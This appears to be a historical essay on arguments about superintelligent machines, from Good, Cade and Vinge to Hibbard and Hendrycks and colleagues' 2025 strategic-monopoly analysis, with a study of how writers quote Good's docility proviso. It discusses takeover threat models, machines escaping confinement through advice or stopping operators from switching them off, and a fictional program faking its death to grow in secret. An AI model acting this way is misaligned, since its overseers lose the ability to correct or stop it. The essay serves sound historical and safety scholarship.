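1. Political leaders will slowly realise that people can build machines with superhuman thinking ability.
2. Building one will take a major national effort, so a country that makes the effort will want to use the machine fully, including for major decisions of national policy.
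3. If the leaders restrict the machine's information, its decisions will be worse. If they don't, they will have virtually surrendered the nation to its judgement.
4. A major nation with such an intelligence in charge will quickly dominate the world, so sooner or later somebody will build one.
5. Other major nations must then hand control to "mechanical ministers" of their own or submit to countries that already have.
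6. The process ends with the whole Earth under "a single supreme central authority", which Cade called a dictatorship of an unparalleled type.

The third step moves too quickly. A government could give the machine all its information and still reject some of its advice. Competition helps to close this gap, because a government that stops to check every recommendation will act more slowly than a rival that doesn't. Invented payoffs show how strong the pressure could be:

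| Payoff to your country | Rival hands over control | Rival keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| You hand over control | 1 | 4 |
| You keep control | 0 | 3 |

Whatever the rival does, your country gains 1 by handing over. Both countries therefore hand over and get 1 each, though they would have had 3 each if neither had. In Conitzer's example in the first section, a player who expected the other to hold back did best to hold back too, so a simple promise could be enough. Here each side gains by breaking the promise, so somebody has to enforce any agreement. This is because a country that goes ahead alone wins in Cade's example, while a player who does so in Conitzer's harms everyone, including himself.

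The last step is also doubtful. If every major nation has a mechanical minister, none has an obvious advantage, and they could end in a stalemate. Or one country might get its machine so early that the others never catch up. Or the machines might merge, as Good had suggested four years before. In that case Good's world government and Cade's dictatorship would be the same thing, a single machine governing former rivals. Good could welcome it because he assumed the machines had good motives.

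Jones's novel *Colossus* came out in the same year and starts with Good's two countries. In Muehlhauser's summary, the United States and the Soviet Union race to develop superintelligent computers, and one of the computers improves itself until it can take control of the planet. Muehlhauser writes that Cade argued the same thing, but Cade's governments give control away through a series of reasonable decisions, while Jones's computer takes it. The difference matters because a reliable off switch might stop a machine that seizes power, but is much less useful to a government that believes it will lose to its rivals if it turns the machine off.

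Muehlhauser also connects Cade's ending with a singleton, Bostrom's later term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be an elected world government, a dictator, Good's oracle or the protective "Sysop" that Yudkowsky suggested in 2000. Cade and Yudkowsky could therefore agree that the world was heading for a singleton, even though Cade dreaded it and Yudkowsky hoped it would offer protection.

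### Vinge: why a ban would fail

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge rejected a general halt to development as a way to keep competition from leading to machine rule. He argued that advances in automation always bring a compelling economic, military or "even artistic" advantage, so laws or customs against them would only ensure "that someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were in "deadly fear" of it. His example of a ban on machines in the form of the human mind was fictional, from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*.

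Vinge's claim about deadly fear is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. Governments that truly expected the machine to destroy them would not want to build it first, and an agreement between them might hold. His argument is more convincing if we stress the words "every advance", because nobody has to decide to build the final machine. A better trading program or missile guidance system is worth having in itself, and a country that gives it up falls a little behind. There may be no single step frightening enough to stop at. In 1998, Good similarly blamed international competition for making a takeover unavoidable.

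Vinge doubted that ownership would matter much once a machine like Good's existed. He wrote that it would be no more humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Before then, he expected truly productive work to become the business of "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". He liked the idea of software that helped teams hold better meetings, but warned that in politics it would enforce the power of whoever wrote the rules. He also repeated Eric Drexler's remark about nanotechnology, that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens.

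Spreading the power widely did not fully reassure him either. He admired the early Internet's anarchy and thought the network might reach the singularity before anything else, but he conceded that a network that woke up together with all of humanity could look like a nightmare.

### Hibbard: regulate the machine's values

Drexler's remark about citizens is close to the main worry in Bill Hibbard's *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005). Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued that societies have moved towards equality partly because people are roughly equal in intelligence. His example was the chess champion Garry Kasparov. By 2005 computers had matched the skills that set Kasparov apart, but they were far from matching those he shared with everyone. Much more intelligent machines would end this rough equality and change who holds power.

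Hibbard described two sources of power in intelligent machines. The first is knowledge of people. He wrote that a person can know about 200 others well, but a sufficiently intelligent machine could know everybody and talk to them all at once, which would give it great power to predict and manipulate economics and politics. The second is force. Rulers have needed the cooperation of citizen soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Intelligent weapons would allow a small group to rule without those soldiers.

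In both cases the machine may be doing exactly as its owners ask. One of the threats Hibbard listed was that machines would rule or own the world, "for themselves or more likely for a human elite". A docile machine would not protect against rule by such an elite. In 1965 Good had asked for a machine docile enough to tell us how to control it, but for Hibbard much would depend on who controlled it.

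His remedy was a broad public movement, like those for consumer safety and the environment, that would press governments to regulate the design of intelligent machines. He wanted the machines to value everyone's long-term happiness and give priority to the least happy. International treaties would extend the rules worldwide, and public money would help regulated projects stay ahead of illegal ones. Anyone who wanted to move their mind into a superior machine would face the same condition and have to accept modified values first, which would deal with the enhanced elite that had troubled Vinge.

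Hibbard considered a complete ban and, like Vinge, expected it to fail, because the benefits were too tempting and the technology would become easier to hide. He preferred to develop the machines under regulation, partly because regulated machines could then detect outlaw ones. Detection would work only if the regulated project was ahead. It would also give the regulator a machine that could watch everybody, the kind of power he wanted to keep from an elite. He relied on the machine's values to prevent abuse, and on democratic politics to choose those values.

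He recognised that democracy might be too slow. If the intelligence explosion followed soon after machines began to affect the public, there might be no time to agree on rules "before those who control the machines also control the world". He hoped the explosion would take longer, because a superintelligence would need a detailed model of the world, which it could learn only through extensive dealings with people that would be hard to conceal. He was also hopeful because he expected the machines to appear first in the most technically advanced countries, which were liberal democracies. That assumption is weaker now that China is one of the leading developers.

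One could also try to prevent an elite from monopolising the machine by giving it to everybody. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard mentions his 2008 paper "Open Source AI". Publishing the code makes it harder to develop a machine in secret, but it also gives the code to the outlaws, which is a serious drawback given how Hibbard himself describes them.

### Strategic monopoly

By 2025 the question had reached national security policy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. If the copies didn't slow one another down, they would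 do the work of a million researchers. Even if progress became only ten times as fast, a decade of development would take a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power. That state could escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps because it could locate every enemy submarine or shoot down every missile. Its rivals would be at its mercy, and at home it might build a surveillance system that nobody could ever overthrow. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from a lesser advantage that would leave nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon that could destroy a rival's power grid and other essential systems.

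They fear the machine as well as the state, and consider loss of control highly likely if anyone starts a recursion at full speed with existing safeguards. They also expect governments to accept that risk if the alternative is to lose to a rival. They recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would tolerate no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, whereas officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more. A race for strategic monopoly could then end in victory for "the AIs themselves". Cade had described much the same bargain in 1966, but the governments in his account knew that they were handing over control, while these would be gambling that they could keep it.

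Hendrycks and colleagues reject a plan for the United States to gather its best researchers and chips in one project to win a monopoly, because China could see the site by satellite and would respond before the project succeeded. They prefer what they call a Multipolar Strategy, based on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by bombing its datacentres. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that this threat will keep the peace. In 1999 Yudkowsky had treated the prospect of mutual sabotage as a reason to let a machine win.

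The deterrent works only if a rival notices the project, concludes that it is dangerous and acts before the project succeeds. A process that fits ten years of progress into one leaves little time for that, and a false alarm could start a war. The strategy also keeps advanced chips and dangerous AI systems away from terrorists and rogue states, so "multipolar" control would rest with a small group of great powers rather than with everyone.

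A version of Good's proposal appears briefly in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an international consortium, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory, and compare it to the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. They note that it has attracted less interest from policymakers, but that is a weak argument against it. Their main objection to a national project is that rivals would attack it rather than accept permanent inferiority, and rivals who belonged to the consortium would have less reason to attack. The harder problem, which Good left open in 1962, is who decides when the members disagree.

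### Is one controller safer than many?

The positions sort fairly well by two questions:

| | One controller or many? | Who or what is the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1947 | Not discussed | Experts who guard their position |
| Good, 1962 | One, under the United Nations | Conflict between machines |
| Cade, 1966 | Competition among many ends in one | A machine that governments put in charge |
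| Vinge, 1993 | Many competitors, whom nobody can stop | Mainly the machine, but also an enhanced elite |
| Hibbard, 2005 | Elected governments, with common rules | A human elite, more probably than the machine |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | A few great powers that deter one another | A dominant state, or the machine if that state loses control |

The writers disagreed partly because they were guarding against different dangers. A single controller removes the danger of conflict and the pressure to race, but makes tyranny easier. Whether a single controller is worthwhile depends on the size of each risk and on whether separate projects would fail independently.

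Suppose, with invented figures, that each project has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its machine, and that one such loss ruins everybody. If there are five projects and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A single project has only a 10 per cent chance of losing control, but suppose that if it keeps control, there is a 30 per cent chance that its owners become tyrants. The total chance of a bad result is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37 per cent. On these figures, one project is slightly safer than five but more dangerous than three, which have about a 27 per cent chance of at least one loss.

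In his example, Conitzer assumed instead that the process is either ruinous no matter who starts it or not ruinous at all. Five projects then carry the same 10 per cent risk as one, and having many controllers looks far better. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Projects that use similar methods will tend to share the same faults, but some will be more careless than others, and racing makes all of them more careless.

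These sums leave out wars between the controllers, which were Good's reason for wanting only one. They also depend on the five projects staying separate, because rival machines can expose one another's bad advice, or resist one another's attempts to take over, only while they are separate. Good expected the machines to connect as soon as they could, and thought people might not be able to tell whether they had.

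## How later writers have quoted and labelled the early texts, 1974 to 2026

In 1962 and 1970, Good wrote about who should control the machine, but later writers seldom quote those papers. They usually quote one paragraph from 1965, which describes the intelligence explosion and ends with the docility proviso. Whether Good sounds hopeful or worried depends a lot on where they end the quotation.

### Lukasiewicz: survival or takeover

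In *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz reworked Good's opening sentence. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, he wrote that either human survival "may depend" on building an ultraintelligent machine early, or the machine may seize control and make people redundant or create some other form of life.

The first half is Good's sentence, with "depends" softened to "may depend". "Redundant" was also in Good's 1965 list of ethical problems, so Lukasiewicz could have taken both halves from the same paper. He changed the claim by joining them with "or", which presents rescue and takeover as alternatives. Good had called the machine necessary, which does not rule out a takeover.

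Lukasiewicz also left out the proviso that the machine be docile. People can try to build a docile machine, but he suggests no comparable step in the passage Muehlhauser quotes.

Lukasiewicz may have thought that advice was pointless. He added that a merely intelligent man probably couldn't predict the effects of an ultraintelligent device, though the temptation to speculate "seems irresistible". Vinge made a similar point in his *Omni* column nine years later. The point also undermines Lukasiewicz's previous sentence, because someone who can't predict the machine's effects can't know that there are only two possibilities. He seems to have noticed this, since he called his own speculation a temptation.

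### Vinge's complaint about Good

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge quoted Good's paragraph, including the proviso, and remarked that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". He didn't accuse Good of overlooking them. The first consequence he named was that such a machine would not be humankind's tool. Later in the essay he discussed human extinction, and minds of roughly human ability that do menial work inside larger ones.

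Vinge mentioned Good again when he discussed Eric Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines, or bind them with rules, so that people could use their results safely. Vinge described this as Good's machine "with a dose of caution", which suggests a little unfairly that Good had shown none. The proviso Vinge had just quoted from Good shows some caution, though not much.

His complaint is reasonable about the 1965 paragraph, where Good mentioned control in only one clause and didn't describe what an uncontrolled machine would do, but it is wrong about Good's work as a whole. Good named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959. In 1970 he described people becoming redundant and dying out, and he explained how a machine could stop its operators from switching it off.

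In the 1970 passage, Good anticipated Vinge's argument against confinement. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his masters, so that a year of his time takes about 32 seconds outside, and who eventually gets free by offering them "helpful advice". Good's machine also escapes by giving advice, but it doesn't need to think quickly. It needs only time and officials who follow its recommendations, so slowing it down would not be enough to stop it.

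Good's papers don't seem to discuss one of the possibilities that troubled Vinge, that minds much like ours might survive as parts of larger ones.

Vinge probably didn't know the other papers. Of the early papers, his bibliography lists only the 1965 one, plus an entry for the Meta-Golden Rule that has no source. The 1959 text was an IBM research report, which a mathematician could easily have missed in 1993. Vinge cited three works of fiction and his own *Omni* column for the spread of alarm from the 1960s to the 1980s. He didn't cite Minsky's warning, although Minsky had written it as an afterword to Vinge's novella.

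### Ten uses of one paragraph

In the book excerpt that Gizmodo published, Barrat complained that people who quote Good almost always leave out two of his ideas, the opening sentence about survival and the proviso about docility. Ten works published over about thirty years, including Barrat's own, give some idea of whether he was right.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested that Good might have been the first to set out the essentials of the scenario, then quoted Good's whole paragraph, including the proviso. The passage is available on Bookmate, an e-book service.

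The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, leaves out Good's condition. It ends the quotation with a full stop after "need ever make", where Good had a comma and then the condition. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), by the statistician Donoho, makes the same cut. Donoho is hopeful about technology but thinks "AI Singularity" is the wrong description of what is happening. He attributes the rapid progress to researchers who share data and code and compete on public challenges.

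Ord and Conitzer stop quoting Good a sentence earlier, before he mentions the last invention, and both mark the cut with an ellipsis. Good's proviso applies only to the claim about the last invention, so neither writer omits a condition from a claim he quotes.

The other three mostly paraphrase Good. Hendrycks and colleagues write that he "warned" of a rapid cycle of improvements that would leave humans behind. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, repeats Good's claim about the last invention but omits its condition. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, summarises the argument and attributes the words "far beyond the human level in all respects" to Good, though they don't appear in the famous paragraph.

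| Work | Use of the 1965 paragraph | Docility proviso | Opening sentence | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Coming Technological Singularity*, 1993 | Quotes it in full | Kept | Absent | Mostly fearful |
| MIRI, undated | Quotes it up to "need ever make" | Dropped | Absent | Fearful, but expects great benefits if the machine has the right goals |
| Barrat, in Gizmodo, 2013 | Paraphrases it and discusses the omissions | Kept | Quoted | Fearful |
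| Bostrom, on Bookmate, 2014 | Quotes it in full | Kept | Absent | Fearful |
| Donoho, 2023 | Quotes it up to "need ever make" | Dropped | Absent | Hopeful, rejects talk of doom |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Paraphrase | Absent | Absent | Fearful |
| El Louadi, 2025 | Paraphrase with a short quotation | Absent | Absent | Doubts extinction, fears concentrated power |
| Ord, 2026 | Stops before the last invention | Absent | Absent | Worried |
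| Klainerman, 2026 | Paraphrases the last-invention claim | Dropped | Absent | Hopeful about AI as a tool, doubts the explosion |
| Conitzer, 2026 | Stops before the last invention | Absent | Absent | Worried |

Barrat was largely right. Only three of the ten keep the proviso, and only he quotes the opening sentence.

If writers cut Good's words to suit their own opinions, hopeful writers should drop the proviso and fearful ones should keep it. The fairest comparison uses the six works that repeat his claim about the last invention, because only they could drop its proviso. Three of the four fearful works keep it, and the other two works, by Donoho and Klainerman, drop it. This pattern is weak evidence of selective quotation, because if chance alone decided which three of the six works kept the proviso, all three would be fearful in 4 of the 20 possible combinations, or one time in five.

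The sample is also small and not random. Several of the writers know one another's work and may have copied the quotation from each other. None of the ten texts is by an enthusiast who wants the explosion to come soon, and such writers have the most to gain from dropping the condition. A larger sample might well show that they quote Good selectively.

The purpose of the quotation explains some cuts better. MIRI quotes Good to answer the question "What is the intelligence explosion?", and a definition doesn't need the proviso. Ord and Conitzer also use him to introduce the mechanism. MIRI then adds its own condition, that the superintelligence must have the right motivations. It might then cure diseases and bring world peace, but with the wrong motivations it might exterminate us or take the resources we live on for some other project. Even a goal that sounds kind could go wrong, since a machine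 told to maximise human happiness might find it easiest to rewire people so that they are happiest "sitting quietly in jars". This is close to Good's 1959 view that the outcome depends on the machine's aim, and the proviso would have supported MIRI's point.

Donoho's cut also weakens his claim that it is easy to see how Good's "charismatic" wording might inspire the "AI Doom" threads he deplores, because it removes the paragraph's only hint that the machine might escape control. He may not have known that anything was missing, since he introduces the passage by way of Kurzweil and could have copied a version that was already shortened. Copying might also explain why a page of Good's sayings on organism.earth puts a full stop in the same place. That page prints the opening sentence directly above the shortened paragraph, so Good seems to promise unconditionally that the machine will save us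 and do all our inventing.

Replacing the condition with a full stop makes Good's claim look unconditional, while an ellipsis at least shows that something is missing. Writers who drop the condition have a partial defence, because Good left it out himself when he restated the claim at the end of his paper.

A paraphrase can change the meaning of a text even when no words are cut from a quotation. Hendrycks and colleagues use the verb "warned" for Good's 1965 paragraph, but there he predicts an explosion without saying whether he regrets it. The verb suits his 1959 report better. They also place Good between Turing and three of today's leading AI researchers, who think an explosion could lead to human extinction, so a reader could easily suppose that Turing's talk and Good's paragraph were about extinction too.

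Donoho treats von Neumann similarly. He changes the wording of the remark about an "essential singularity" and prints it as von Neumann's own words, although Ulam was paraphrasing a conversation. He then supposes that von Neumann was gloomy because he was dying and because the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs. But Ulam's recollection doesn't clearly show that von Neumann was gloomy.

### Muehlhauser's timeline as an interpretation

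Muehlhauser quoted more widely than most of these writers. His timeline runs from 1863 to 1993 and collects new ideas "related to AI as a potential catastrophic risk". He left out texts that were only about whether AI was possible or when it would arrive. He wanted to show that the ideas developed over decades as they passed from person to person, rather than coming from "a Few Great Men".

He was therefore sorting ideas rather than authors. A text can contribute to the study of catastrophe even if its author expected none or didn't discuss it. Von Neumann is on the list because he described automata that make better automata, though he said nothing about danger. Readers would be misled if they took the timeline as a list of people who were worried.

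Some of Muehlhauser's summaries encourage that mistake. He introduces Good's 1959 passage as describing a route to "dangerous machine takeover", but in the passage he quotes, Good names Utopia as well as extermination. He writes that Butler "worries" about machines and quotes the lines about their supremacy and the war to the death, but omits the passage in which Butler expects them to treat us well. His quotation from Turing's 1951 talk stops just before the reference to *Erewhon*, on which much of the dispute over Turing's irony depends. His entry on Moravec is more balanced, since it includes both the threat from machines and the recommendation to hurry.

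He also leaves out some evidence on the hopeful side. He cites Good's 1965 paper but doesn't quote it, so readers see its opening sentence only in Lukasiewicz's version, which is already partly a warning.

The headings use recent theoretical terms to describe old stories. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program that has learned to improve itself fakes its own death so it can grow in secret. Muehlhauser labels this a "treacherous turn", a term from Bostrom's then-unpublished book. Such labels help readers trace the history of a present-day idea, but they can make a novelist look like an early safety researcher.

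In the comments, one reader called the selection cherry-picked because it left out the many qualified people who doubted these dangers. Muehlhauser asked readers to tell him of anyone who had criticised the ideas before 1993. Arthur Samuel of IBM had done so in 1960, in a reply to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, but the timeline mentions neither man.

### Did the founders of AI ignore safety?

Wiener and Samuel are also relevant to a claim in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He wrote that the pioneers of AI expected machines to reach human intelligence soon but mostly didn't consider that machines might then surpass it. In his view, they didn't express even token concern about safety.

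The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, which gave the field its name, supports him. John McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote it in 1955. They listed self-improvement among the topics and thought a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, but they did not discuss what might go wrong if it did.

Wiener did. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which the journal *Science* published in May 1960, he argued roughly as follows:

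1. A machine that learns can outdo the person who programmed it. Samuel's own draughts program had learned to beat him.
2. Such a machine may act so fast that people can't understand what it is doing in time to stop it.
3. People must therefore make sure beforehand that the purpose they give it is the one they really want.

He compared the danger to tales in which magic grants a wish too literally, as Minsky would do 24 years later. He also raised a problem with docility before Good proposed it. He wrote that we want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. If he was right, Good's machine would become harder to keep docile as it grew more capable.

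Samuel published a refutation in the same journal that September. He denied that a machine has a will of its own. He argued that, apart from malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by the programmer's rules. He allowed that one machine might design and build a more capable one, but only after somebody had instructed it how to proceed.

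Samuel's argument is a good answer to anyone who fears that machines will spontaneously rebel, but a weaker one to Wiener, who feared that people would give a machine the wrong purpose. If a machine's output comes only from what people put in, it will also reflect their mistakes. Samuel's rule that each step follows from human instructions is also not very reassuring once the chain of machines is long, because a programmer can write every instruction without foreseeing the results.

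Whether this exchange refutes Bostrom depends on who counts as a founder. His claim holds up fairly well if the founders are those who attended the Dartmouth meeting. Wiener was not there, and McCarthy later said he had chosen the name "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid accepting Wiener as a guru or arguing with him. Minsky and Solomonoff were there, but their warnings, discussed earlier, date from 1984 and 1985, almost thirty years later. If the founders include Turing, Wiener and Good, then three of the most important founders had publicly discussed the danger by 1960.

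Samuel is a difficult case on either definition, because he attended the Dartmouth workshop and he considered the danger in print and dismissed it. Bostrom could cite him as a pioneer who wasn't worried, but not as one who gave the matter no thought. The others' silence is also uncertain evidence, since people don't publish every worry. We know of Minsky's remark about turning the universe into computers only because Drexler remembered it.

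Bostrom qualified his claim that safety was not part of the founding programme. He wrote "for the most part", and in a note he named Wiener as an exception and cited later warnings by Good and Minsky. With those qualifications, the claim is right. Readers who repeat it without them imply that nobody had raised the subject, when it had been raised but neglected.

### Who first warned of extinction?

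El Louadi traces the case for existential risk to a "classic chain" that he credits to Good in 1965 and Bostrom in 2014. The links are an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment, in which the machine's goals differ from ours in a way that kills us. Good's paragraph contains the first two but not the third, which is in Bostrom's book. Good implies only that a machine might not be docile. The credit is fair for the two writers together, but a reader could easily think that Good forecast lethal machines in 1965. The 1959 report would have been a better source, because there Good connects the explosion to possible extermination and to the aims that people give the machines.

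El Louadi also counts sixty years without an explosion as evidence against Good. That is partly right, because Good wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. But Good predicted an explosion only once such a machine existed, and nobody had built one when El Louadi wrote in November 2025, so that prediction remained untested. El Louadi's stronger argument was that existing systems showed no sustained ability to improve themselves, which bears on whether an explosion is near. A year later, Conitzer thought the newest systems' abilities made recursive self-improvement seem plausible.

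Klainerman starts from the 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI researchers said the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He finds the "true origin" of that warning in Vinge's 1983 column. But in the lines he quotes, Vinge predicts only that the world will "pass far beyond our understanding", which does not imply extinction. Vinge named extinction as a possibility in 1993, ten years after the column.

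Vinge was not the first to write on the subject either. Good had written about extermination 24 years before Vinge's column, and in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which Muehlhauser lists, robots kill every human but one. Klainerman mentions Good only for the argument about the last invention, and so presents Good as the source of the mechanism and Vinge as the source of the fear. But with the proviso restored, Good's paragraph hints at more danger than the lines from Vinge do.

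Klainerman has a better case on influence than on priority. Vinge apparently hadn't read Good's 1959 report, and nothing suggests that the people who signed the 2023 extinction warning got their fears from it. Vinge's own influence is easier to trace, through Yudkowsky. But any influence on the warning would have come through someone who, in 1996, read Vinge and concluded that people should reach the singularity as fast as possible. Donoho gives a different history, in which Yudkowsky and his circle turned to the danger after Kurzweil popularised the singularity in 2005. That order is wrong, because Yudkowsky had published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001.
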